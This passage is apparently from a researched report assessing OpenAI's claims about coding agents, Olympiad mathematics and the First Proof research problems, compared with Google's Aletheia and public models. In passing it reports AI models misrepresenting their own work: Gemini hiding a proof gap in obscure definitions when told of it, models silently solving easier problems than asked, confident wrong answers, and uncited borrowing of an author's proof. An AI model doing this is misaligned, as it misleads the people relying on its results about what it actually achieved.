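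In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki also explained how this was changing his job. A head of research normally protects long-term ideas from the pressure to improve the current model. But he now expected the current model's quality to soon have a large effect on the pace of OpenAI's research, because the models would be doing so much of the work.

### Is more code more finished work?

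Most of these figures measure activity, and a company can produce far more code without finishing much more of its planned work. Two 2026 studies of large groups of programmers tested this. Both came out after Pachocki's interview but cover the same period.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for the tools and did not limit their use. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, not Codex, so the study is evidence about coding agents in general.

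The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers had averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025, and in April 2026 they averaged 44.3. To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person first used an AI tool, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their main model has the form

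log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + β₁ × uses AI + β₂ × log(1 + lines written with AI so far).

The β₁ term measures the immediate jump in output when someone adopts AI, which was about 12%. The β₂ term lets the gain grow with experience. At the level of use in April 2026, the two terms added up to 0.38. Because the model works in logarithms, this means AI use multiplied output by e^0.38, or 1.46. The model therefore attributes a rise of about 46% to AI use, compared with 109% in the raw figures. Two stricter methods gave smaller and statistically weaker estimates. OpenAI's 70% looks like the same kind of raw before-and-after figure, so the part that Codex caused could be much smaller.

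The extra pull requests at this company were substantive. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total number of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is the study's best evidence that quality held up. But people were also looking less closely, so they may have missed faults that would otherwise have led to reversals. The proportion of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers each had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and they approved more of them without comment.

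Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and the cost per pull request increased more than tenfold.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how much of the extra code reached users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and the AI tools they tracked included Codex. They compared what each developer did after adopting an AI tool with what a similarly active developer did after the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

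Developers who had adopted everything up to the latest autonomous agents wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but they made only 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes), worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases (finished versions for other people to use). On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

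Their explanation is that code and human work are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other and zero when it can't at all. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at 0.25. Suppose that at some stage of the work, 1% more code would by itself raise output by 0.5%. Their formula then implies that doubling the code would raise output by 21%. An unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%, because people would still have to review the code, fit it together and choose what to release.

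The study provides little evidence about internal software, which is most of what OpenAI's researchers write. Experiments don't need customers, and they may need less review than products do. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer repositories but only 12% in old ones, and code for a new experiment is often new. AI researchers may therefore get more out of coding agents than the average programmer does.

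Experiments still have other bottlenecks, including design, which Pachocki kept for himself. Suppose an experiment takes three days to design, five to code, five to run and two to analyze. If an agent cuts the coding to two days, as in his example, the whole experiment takes 12 days instead of 15. Even instant coding would only bring it down to ten. The researcher could have agents prepare several experiments at once, but she would need more computing power to run them and would still have to interpret the results.

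## What did the Mathematical Olympiad results show?

OpenAI had long used mathematics to measure its reasoning models because, as Pachocki explained in April, solutions stay easy to judge as the problems get harder, from simple exercises to the Olympiad to research. Failures are also clear. If a model solves nearly every school problem but no Olympiad problem, its developers know that it lacks something, and they can give it similar problems after more training to see whether it can now solve them.

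Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, measured AI's progress in math by how long a typical problem takes the best human solvers. In a post reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, he estimated about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (a set of school word problems), one minute for MATH (a harder set), ten for AIME (an American contest) and 100 for the IMO. Another tenfold step would be 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. That is roughly two working days, close to the size of task Pachocki wanted an intern to handle.

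Olympiad answers are harder to mark than AIME answers. A program can mark the AIME by comparing each answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, with the key. An Olympiad answer is a proof that may run to several pages, and someone who knows the subject has to read it.

In OpenAI's August 2025 podcast *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, Pachocki said Olympiads suited the company because they require little knowledge but hours of hard thought, and earlier models had known a lot without thinking very hard. His colleague Szymon Sidor recalled that the two of them had once considered defining AGI as the ability to solve every Olympiad problem. They thought a model that good at mathematical reasoning should be able to disrupt any field that people can describe mathematically.

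By the time of that podcast, Pachocki was less sure that math scores showed much about a model's other abilities, because developers had learned to train models that were much better at math than at, say, writing. OpenAI was more optimistic in its December 2025 post on GPT-5.2, which presented gains on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, as a sign of stronger general reasoning. Contest results can't settle whether math gains carry over to other subjects, because the contests test only math.

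### The gold medal of July 2025

Wei announced OpenAI's result on Saturday, 19 July 2025. The experimental model worked under the contestants' rules: two sessions of four and a half hours, the official problem statements, no internet and no tools. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former Olympiad medalists graded them independently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI said it had not trained this general-purpose reasoning model specifically for the IMO. It also said the model used substantial computing power during the test, but did not say how much.

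*OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reported that the organizers had asked AI companies to hold their results until 28 July. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied on X that an organizer had asked the company only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. Google DeepMind announced its own gold medal two days after OpenAI, for the same five problems. Willison added to his account a pointed remark about the timing by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

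The dispute was partly about courtesy to the teenagers who had just competed. But OpenAI had also chosen its own graders instead of using the IMO's, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records. This mattered because the model's score of 35 points was exactly the cutoff for gold. If an official grader had deducted a single point, the medal would have been silver. OpenAI published the proofs, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) credits the model with solving all five problems without a logical gap.

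Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was more impressed by the model's reliability than by the difficulty of the problems it solved. The model had one submission per problem and got five long proofs right. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems in steps of five. He rated the five problems that the model solved at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and problem 6 at 50. Only one other year since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or below. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and its AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 in 2024, so the medal required no ability that AI systems hadn't already shown.

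The OpenAI and Google models approached Problem 1, the easiest for people, differently from Chen. In the problem, *n* straight lines must cover a triangular array of points with *n* points along each side. Chen's solution first shows that when *n* is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The boundary has 3(*n* − 1) points, and a line that doesn't follow a side meets at most two of them. Without a side line, *n* lines would therefore cover at most 2*n* boundary points, which is too few. Removing the side line leaves a smaller triangle and one fewer line, so repeating the step reduces the problem to *n* = 3. Chen explains this reduction in one sentence, while the models each wrote paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI attributes their longer approach to a lack of spatial intuition.

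Much of the gap between the experimental model and the public ones depended on how people ran them. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new contests, found that every publicly available model scored below 40% on the 2025 problems, even though each model generated 32 solutions per problem and picked its best. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then ran three public models through a repeated process of checking and revision. The model writes a solution and improves it. A second prompt makes the same model act as a strict grader and list errors, the model repairs them, and the cycle repeats until the solution passes five checks in a row. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved all of the six problems except problem 6. GPT-5 came out after the contest and might have seen the problems,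 but the other two had not.

### Problem 6

The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that Matilda can place on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles can differ in size but can't overlap.

The obvious approach is to leave the diagonal uncovered. The first and last rows then need one strip each, and every other row needs two, one on each side of its hole, for a total of 2*n* − 2, or 4,048. This is the minimum for holes on the diagonal. There are 2*n* − 2 squares that share an edge with a hole, and no two of them can belong to the same tile, because any rectangle containing both also contains a hole.

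Moving the holes helps, even on a 4 × 4 grid. Here each dot is an uncovered square and each letter is a tile:

```
Diagonal: 6 tiles        Best: 5 tiles

 .  A  A  A               A  .  B  B
 B  .  C  C               A  C  C  .
 D  D  .  E               .  C  C  D
 F  F  F  .               E  E  .  D
```

In the better arrangement, four small tiles form a pinwheel around a square one. The pattern extends to any grid whose side is a perfect square. If *n* = *k*², then (*k* − 1)² square tiles of side *k* fill the interior and 4(*k* − 1) smaller ones fill the edges, for a total of *n* + 2√*n* − 3. Since 2025 is 45², Matilda needs 1,936 square tiles and 176 at the edges, or 2,112 in all. Chen (2025) gives the same answer in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*.

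A separate proof is needed to show that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. Listing the column of each hole, row by row from the top, gives the numbers from 1 to *n* in some order. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres states that the lengths of the longest increasing and longest decreasing sequences one can pick out of such a list, without reordering it, multiply to at least *n*. The two lengths therefore add up to at least 2√*n*, which is 90 here. The tiling proof uses these two sequences to mark at least *n* + 2√*n* − 3 squares, no two of which can share a tile. When the holes lie on the diagonal, the longest increasing sequence has 2,025 numbers and the longest decreasing one has a single number. Replacing 90 with their sum, 2,026, gives 4,048 again.

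Starting with small grids will probably mislead a solver. In *Vibe Reasoning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 compute exact minimums with a program, and the results fit a simple rule: multiply *n* by 3, subtract 1, halve the result and round down.

| Grid side *n* | Holes on the diagonal | The simple rule | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
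| 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| 2025 | 4,048 | 3,037 | 2,112 |

The rule is right seven times in a row before it fails, and exhaustive search becomes impractical by about *n* = 16, so there are few larger cases to test it on. A model working under contest rules can't run a search. Only six of about 600 human contestants solved the problem.

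When asked for the answer directly, GPT-5 confidently gave 4,048, which was wrong. OpenAI's experimental model had also failed to solve the problem in July, but Pachocki said it correctly recognized that it had made no progress. A supervisor loses far less time to an intern who knows they are stuck than to one who confidently hands in a wrong answer.

### Has an OpenAI model solved it since?

In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki listed problem 6 among the milestones OpenAI's models had reached. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published which model solved it, when, or how much help it had. Published work by others shows what AI models could do around that time.

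Wu and colleagues' own experiment succeeded in December 2025, with a good deal of help. A person told GPT-5 to check small cases by program, which ruled out 4,048 as the answer. The person then pointed out that 2025 is a perfect square and suggested looking at other perfect squares, and GPT-5 found the pattern and the answer, 2,112. It repeatedly failed to prove that no arrangement could do better, so the researchers gave that part to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Wu and colleagues describe their prompts as generic, but they acknowledge in an appendix that the person seems to have told Gemini directly which proof method to use. The proof also looks doubtful, because Gemini's way of marking squares worked for only 98% of random arrangements in one test, and a lower bound has to hold for every arrangement. The answer is secure, though, because in February lean-tom (2026), a member of the Lean proof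 language community, posted a complete machine-checked proof of about 4,700 lines.

OpenAI's released models improved quickly on problems of this kind in the months before Pachocki's interview. Apex 2025 is a set of twelve very hard contest problems, including problem 6, and is graded only on final answers. Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on Apex 2025* lists scores of 13.5% for GPT-5.2, from December, and 54.2% for GPT-5.4, from March. An unreleased model could therefore plausibly have solved problem 6 by the time of the interview. But the answer had been on the web since the previous July and could have been in the training data of later models, so a success in early 2026 would be weaker evidence of insight than one on the day of the contest.

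Public models still had difficulty producing a full proof after the interview. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models, including OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, four attempts each at 100 Olympiad problems in combinatorics, the math of counting and arranging things. None solved problem 6. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 65.4%, and problems that asked for an explicit construction were among the hardest for the leading models. A scaffold helped here too. *STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had several copies of GPT-5.5 propose steps, challenge them and keep track of which strategies had failed, and reports that this system reached 2,112 along with a lower bound.

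### The Olympiad in 2026

After the next Olympiad, held in Shanghai in July 2026, the contest was no longer useful for ranking the best models. The Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote both announced perfect scores of 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), and RedNote said it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. In an informal test, the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other systems, including one from OpenAI, and reported 42 points for each.

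Gold-level scores also became cheap. Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran eight models on the 2026 problems and had the proofs graded blind. Its *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, at a cost of 12 cents. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), NVIDIA published the training data, code and finished models behind its own 2026 entry, which used no tools either.

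Even a perfect score leaves much of a researcher's work untested. The setters of problem 6 chose a grid of side 2025, a perfect square, which gave a clue to anyone who noticed. Chen writes that the solution is more complicated for other grid sizes. A researcher who needed to tile a grid of side 2,000 would get no such clue, and might first have to work out that tiles were the right way to think about the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI similarly listed choosing the right abstractions and handling ambiguous problem statements among the parts of research that benchmarks can miss. It had just tried its newest model on First Proof, whose problems came from mathematicians' own research.

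## How did OpenAI's model do on the ten First Proof problems?

OpenAI's unreleased model probably solved five of the ten problems, with human help that may have broken the rules. A firmer verdict isn't possible, because nobody formally graded the first round and OpenAI's staff prompted the model by hand.

### The test

Eleven mathematicians released the problems on 5 February 2026. The group included Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal in 2014, and Daniel Spielman of Yale, who set problem 6. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that each problem had come up in one member's research, and that member had proved it in about five pages or less but had not made the proof public. The group posted encrypted answers online and promised to unlock them on 13 February.

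The organizers kept the answers secret because AI models are good at searching the literature and recognizing known results behind unfamiliar wording. When a model proves a published theorem, it is hard to tell whether it worked out the proof or found it. The precaution didn't work perfectly, because Hairer had earlier posted a very short sketch of his proof for problem 1 on his home page, and a proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 turned out to exist already.

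Most of the problems are lemmas, minor theorems used as steps in proving a larger one. In *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) compared them to the small problems a mathematician might give a talented graduate student. This work is close to what OpenAI wanted from an intern, since someone else has already chosen the question and set up the concepts needed to answer it. The organizers said they were testing only this stage of research, which is the last and the most clearly specified. OpenAI thought a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the ten problems in a week.

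*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) quotes the organizers' rules, which required the AI to produce a proof on its own, to the standard of published mathematics. People could not contribute mathematical ideas or help the AI find the core of a problem. The organizers, Abouzaid and his colleagues, also asked participants to share a complete transcript if they could. But they could not enforce any of this and had no grading scheme. They called the exercise an experiment, not a benchmark.

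### How OpenAI produced its answers

OpenAI was then training a model, and its main aim was to make the model's reasoning more rigorous, so that it could think for many hours and still be confident in its conclusions. James Lee gave it the problems over the first weekend, and it solved problems 9 and 10. Training continued through the week, and Lee estimated that later versions solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4.

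OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems at 12:00 a.m. Pacific time on 14 February, just after the deadline. Pachocki wrote on social media that, based on feedback from experts, at least six (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had "a high chance of being correct". In remarks quoted by The Sociable, he called the project a "side-sprint" and admitted that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". By 20 February OpenAI had concluded that its proof for problem 2 was wrong and reduced its claim to "at least five". It said several others were still under review.

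In the same statement, OpenAI disclosed four kinds of human involvement:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- After experts had read some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them.
- Staff passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts.

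The retry suggestions are the hardest to reconcile with the rules. If a model has tried three approaches to a problem and two are dead ends, telling the next version which one to retry gives it no mathematics but saves it much of the search. Choosing which approach to pursue is also a large part of what a supervisor does for a student. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* called the prompting "rule-breaking". OpenAI didn't say which problems had involved retry suggestions.

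Asking for clarification is easier to defend, because journal referees routinely ask human authors for it. Feng and colleagues thought a proof could still count as autonomous after such a request if the whole exchange was public and the human messages contained no mathematical ideas. But they recognized that only an expert knows which step to ask about.

Choosing among several attempts can greatly raise a model's score. If a model has a 20% chance of proving a lemma in one attempt, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one correct proof. If an expert can recognize that proof and submits it, the model's apparent success rate rises from 20% to 67%. Feng and colleagues read the rules as allowing experts to select among attempts, but considered this a potentially huge advantage that had little to do with the AI's own ability.

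Lee said it was incredible to watch a model "get tangibly smarter day by day", but these kinds of help may also explain some of the improvement. The version that solved problem 4 had more training than the one that had failed, but the problem had also been tried before, and the later version may have had a hint from an earlier attempt. OpenAI later added an appendix with prompts and examples that "aim to simulate" the manual exchanges. Outsiders can't use simulated exchanges to work out how much each factor contributed. According to The Stack, OpenAI believed by then that a simple prompting strategy would be enough for problems of this kind.

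### Problem 6, step by step

Problem 6 is the easiest of OpenAI's successes to explain, and it is probably the one from the field of Pachocki's doctorate.

In a graph, the points are vertices and the lines that join some pairs of them are edges. Give every vertex a number. For each edge, take the difference between the numbers at its two ends and square it, then add up the results for all the edges. Call the total the energy. (If the numbers were voltages and the edges were identical one-ohm resistors, this would be the power that the circuit uses.) The Laplacian matrix *L* is a compact way of writing the sum. If *x* is the list of numbers, then

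*x*ᵀ*Lx* = sum over all edges *uv* of (*x*ᵤ − *x*ᵥ)².

For any set *S* of vertices, the edges with both ends in *S* have their own Laplacian, *L*_S. The set is ε-light if these edges account for at most a fraction ε of the total energy, whatever numbers the vertices are given. This is equivalent to the matrix ε*L* − *L*_S being positive semidefinite. A set with no internal edges is ε-light for every ε, so lightness is a relaxed version of that condition.

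In the complete graph on 100 vertices, where every pair is joined, a set *S* is ε-light for ε = 0.1 exactly when it has at most ten vertices. If *S* has ten, we can put 1 on one of them, −1 on another, and 0 on the remaining 98 vertices of the graph. The edge between the two nonzero vertices contributes 2² = 4 to the energy. Each of the other 98 vertices has an edge to both of them, and those 196 edges contribute 1 each, so the total energy is 200. Eight of those 98 vertices are in *S*, so the energy inside *S* is 4 + 16 = 20, exactly 10% of the total. No other choice of numbers gives the internal edges a larger share, so *S* is 0.1-light. With eleven vertices in *S*, the internal energy would be 22, or 11%, which is too much.

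Trees, which are connected graphs without loops, behave very differently. Removing any edge splits a tree in two. If every vertex on one side of the edge is given the value 0 and every vertex on the other side the value 1, that edge carries all the energy. A light set in a tree therefore can't contain both ends of any edge.

In the complete graph, the largest ε-light sets have about ε*n* vertices, where *n* is the total number. Spielman's problem is to determine whether every graph has an ε-light set with at least *c*ε*n* vertices, where the constant *c* > 0 is the same for all graphs and for every ε between 0 and 1. The graph might have tight clusters joined by a few crucial edges, and the same set has to satisfy the condition for every choice of numbers.

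When the organizers tried the problem on public models, GPT-5.2 Pro replied that it couldn't answer, though it correctly showed that *c* can't be more than 1/2. Gemini 3 Deep Think produced a claimed proof that became very vague near the end. In *An Attempt at "First Proof"* (2026), a researcher who spent longer on the problem with Gemini reports that the model, when repeatedly told about a gap, hid it "deeper and deeper into funny-looking definitions".

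OpenAI's *First Proof?* (2026) answers yes, with *c* = 1/256. Its proof first rescales the edges' matrices so that they sum to the identity matrix. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix for a group of edges is then the largest share of the energy that the group can take. The task is therefore to find a big set whose internal edges have a matrix with no eigenvalue above ε.

The model doesn't build that set directly. It colors a quarter of the vertices, one at a time, using 16/ε colors (rounded up), and keeps a running matrix *M* of the edges whose two ends have the same color. All the eigenvalues of *M* have to stay below a barrier *u*, which starts at ε/2 and rises by ε/*n* with each vertex colored. To measure how close they are to the barrier, the proof uses a potential,

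Φ = sum over the eigenvalues λ of *M* of 1/(*u* − λ),

which becomes enormous if even one eigenvalue gets near *u*. This barrier method was not new. Spielman had invented it with Joshua Batson and Nikhil Srivastava, who is also one of First Proof's organizers.

At every step, the model uses an averaging argument to show that some uncolored vertex can take some color without raising the potential. An edge between an uncolored vertex and a colored one is added to *M* only if the two end up with the same color, which happens for one of the 16/ε choices. The possible additions, summed over every uncolored vertex and every color, are therefore at most the identity matrix. At least three quarters of the vertices are still uncolored, so this sum is spread over at least (3*n*/4) × (16/ε) = 12*n*/ε combinations of vertex and color. The barrier method assigns each combination a value and can accept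 any value up to 1. The average is at most 1/6 + 1/12, or 1/4, so at least one acceptable combination always exists.

When a quarter of the vertices have colors, the barrier has risen to at most 3ε/4. The edges within each color are only part of *M*, so every color forms an ε-light set, and the proof uses the largest. With a million vertices and ε = 0.1, the method colors 250,000 vertices in 160 colors, so some color must have at least 1,563 vertices. The constant 1/256 guarantees only 391, because the model rounded by more than large graphs require so that the bound would also cover small ones.

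Spielman's own proof also uses a barrier, but it grows a single set and has to control two quantities, a modified potential and a measure of the edges leaving the set. It gives a better constant, 1/42. He had found the proof years earlier while working on a paper about fast equation solvers, but left it out because the paper didn't need it. The coloring lets the model avoid his second quantity. This use of coloring is a real idea, though it adapts a known method, and it may be among those that impressed Pachocki.

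Other people could check the argument and build on it. *Milking the pages 31–34 proof for First Proof Q6* (2026), a note dated four days after OpenAI's release, keeps the same proof but adjusts its numbers to improve the constant from 1/256 to 1/20.

### What the mathematicians found

The organizers published comments on each problem with their answers, but the comments are about public models. They had given the problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on 4 and 5 February, with no follow-up questions. The table compares their findings with OpenAI's 20 February assessment of its own proofs and with the results of Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind.

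| Problem | Field | Best attempts by public models | OpenAI's unreleased model | Aletheia (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stochastic analysis | Cited Hairer's sketch as a full proof | Not claimed | No answer |
| 2 | Representation theory | Key step impossible | Claimed, then withdrawn | Correct |
| 3 | Algebraic combinatorics | Trivial answer, or a different problem | Not claimed | No answer |
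| 4 | Polynomial inequalities | Strategy could not work | Probably correct | No answer |
| 5 | Algebraic topology | Right statement, sketchy or garbled proof | Probably correct | Correct |
| 6 | Graph theory | No proof | Probably correct | No answer |
| 7 | Lattices in Lie groups | Relied on a false lemma | Not claimed | Correct |
| 8 | Symplectic geometry | Repairable gap | Not claimed | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
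| 9 | Tensors | Essentially correct | Probably correct | Correct |
| 10 | Numerical linear algebra | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |

The first two problems that OpenAI's model solved, 9 and 10, were the two that public models could already do. Problem 9 is a variant of a theorem its author had published in 2024. On problem 10, Tamara Kolda judged that the best AI solution was faster than her own and planned to borrow from it. She then found its main idea in an older paper, which the AI had not cited. On problem 5, the public models stated the right result and followed the outline of an earlier paper, as the human proof did, but got details wrong. The strongest evidence that OpenAI's model was better than the public models therefore comes from problems 4 and 6, which neither the public models nor Aletheia solved.

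In several of their failures, the public models answered an easier question than the one posed. Problem 3 was to find a random process that settles into a given pattern of probabilities but isn't defined by the formula for those probabilities. The models often used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that uses that formula and works for any pattern. In some attempts at problem 2, they used different functions for different cases, although the problem required a single function for every case. They did not always mention that they had solved a weaker problem.

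Problem 2 also shows how a wrong proof got past OpenAI and the experts it consulted. The best public attempt correctly reduced the problem to showing that a certain integral is not zero. It then used a function that was nonzero only in a small region, where the integral would be easy to work out. Paul Nelson, who set the problem, pointed out that no such function exists. For any function the problem allows, multiplying the input by certain constants only multiplies the output by a nonzero factor. A function that is nonzero at one point must therefore also be nonzero at all the rescaled points, including those outside the small region.

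OpenAI's proof reaches the same kind of integral and then relies on the same kind of function, a "Howe vector", whose existence it treats as a known result. The proof seems to have failed for the same reason. A reader who trusted the reference would have found the rest convincing. OpenAI said it gave up the proof because of the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

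The model's attempt at problem 1 is hard to judge for a related reason. It reached the right answer using a test quantity much like the one in Hairer's proof. But it called its central proposition a "convenient repackaging" of estimates scattered through the literature, so a referee would have to work through several long papers to check whether they contain what the proof needs. On problem 7, the model claimed to construct an object of the kind the question asked about, while Aletheia and the public models gave flawed proofs that no such object could exist.

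Even correct AI proofs disappointed some of the organizers. Mohammed Abouzaid told Howlett that those he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", whereas he and his colleagues were trying to build the mathematics of the 21st. His notes on problem 8 illustrate the difference. The problem is to determine whether a surface made of flat pieces can be smoothed in a way that respects a certain geometric structure. The public models smoothed each corner and each edge separately but did not check that the pieces would fit together. Abouzaid wrote that a lot of calculation in coordinates could repair the proof, but that this approach would become extremely burdensome in any more general setting. His own proof avoids most of that calculation, and experts can readily extend it to higher dimensions.

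Pachocki replied in April that at least one of the model's proofs was much shorter than the intended one. He may have meant problem 6, where the model's proof fills about four pages and has fewer quantities to control than Spielman's. He and Abouzaid were partly talking about different things. Abouzaid cared about whether a proof helps mathematicians solve the next problem, which a short proof doesn't always do. But someone working on a larger project may only need to know that a lemma is true, and a clumsy but correct proof is enough for that.

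Checking correctness was the bigger problem. The organizers set up an online forum where mathematicians could discuss solutions, and they soon found that some were "nearly impossible to vet", according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the AI systems had together solved perhaps eight problems, but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The systems would cite a real theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or make a fatal mistake in the middle of a tedious calculation, where it was easy to miss.

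### Google DeepMind's Aletheia

Aletheia solved six problems, while OpenAI's model solved five, and Aletheia's developers documented the human involvement much better. Feng and colleagues pasted in the problem statements unchanged. One part of the agent generated proofs and another checked them. Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a fixed prompt, then reviewed the result again and wrote it up. Nobody replied to the system or edited its mathematics. The team emailed its solutions to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline, and Abouzaid later confirmed they arrived in time.

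The headline figure of six still involved some human selection. The team ran two versions of Aletheia with different underlying models and used its own expertise to choose a preferred solution for each problem. One version got four problems right and the other got five, if problem 8 counts. Experts, some partly affiliated with Google, then judged whether each proof would be publishable after minor revisions.

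The seven experts who read the proof for problem 8 disagreed over that standard. None found an error, but two thought a crucial step, extending the smoothing from the corners along the edges, was too sketchy to count as a proof. Nobody appears to have settled the matter since. Spielman's co-organizer Shmuel Weinberger had listed problem 7 as open in a 2023 book. A later check of that problem, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), treats one version's proof as valid and the other's as invalid, in agreement with DeepMind's experts. The researchers helped their AI checker with the invalid proof by first removing a second argument that might have distracted it and spelling out an assumption that specialists take for granted.

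Aletheia was also better at detecting its own failures. Both versions returned nothing for problems 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the final review rejected a candidate proof for problem 3. Feng and colleagues designed it this way because they believe many mathematicians would give up some problem-solving power for greater reliability. OpenAI published ten attempts but stood by five, so a user who received all ten without expert advice would have had to work out which five to trust.

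OpenAI's system and Google's Aletheia both solved problems 5, 9 and 10. OpenAI's also solved 4 and 6, while Aletheia solved 2, 7 and probably 8, for a combined total of eight if problem 8 is counted. Scientific American reports that public models solved two problems in the organizers' tests, and that outside groups who built scaffolds of several cooperating models during the week solved only one more. The gap between the public models and the two companies' systems could reflect stronger unreleased models, better scaffolds or undisclosed human help. Aletheia's record makes it less likely that human help explains most of the gap, at least for Google.

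### The second round

The organizers designed the next round to remove these doubts. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round's verdicts as "informal community consensus" and lists the autonomy of that round's AI systems as "not verified". That consensus supports OpenAI's five proofs, but no referee has formally passed them.

This time the organizers ran every system themselves, on their own cloud machines, with no human interaction and a 24-hour limit. About 30 specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each one. The organizers admitted only publicly available models and scaffolds built on them. That excluded unreleased systems like the one OpenAI had used in February, so the second round couldn't test the February result directly. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and academic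 teams entered three scaffolds. The first round had no funding, but for the second the project accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The organizers published the results on 10 June 2026. Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. On problem 5, one system found a new approach that impressed the referees. On problem 4, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. Nature concluded that the systems "didn't live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians", which is a much higher standard than an intern's.

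*ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper on the scaffold entered by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, reports that the scaffold solved six problems for about $350 each. Given a single query per problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four of the nine that the paper analyzes, for about $12 each. The scaffold might have solved a seventh, but repeated errors connecting to OpenAI's servers kept it from answering problem 6.

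Solving four of nine problems with one query and no human help is better than the two of ten that public models solved in February. The new problems were also probably harder for AI, since the organizers had tried them on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 before choosing them, and none had solved any within the 30-minute limit. The comparison is rough, because the two sets cover different topics and the second allowed human proofs of up to eight pages. But it suggests that within four months, OpenAI's customers could buy a model that did, without help, a good part of what the company's unreleased model had done with help. The organizers planned to test and grade a third batch between August and October 2026.

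The referees' reports from the second round also describe weaknesses that would matter to anyone supervising such a system. The AI proofs tended to explain routine steps in detail and treat the hardest ones briefly, sometimes only appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem. Several solutions to problem 2 borrowed his phrasing, terminology and even the labels in his argument without citing him. The organizers said they would have treated this as plagiarism if a human author had done it.

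## What did GPT-5.2 contribute to the physics of gluons and gravitons?

In early 2026 GPT-5.2 worked on a physics question that, unlike the First Proof problems, had no known answer. It found a short formula for a gluon scattering amplitude that textbooks treat as zero. A second paper, less than three weeks later, extended the result to gravitons. These are probably the physics results Pachocki had in mind in April. Both times, physicists chose the problem and knew where to look, and the model then did much of the mathematics.

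### Why the amplitude should be zero

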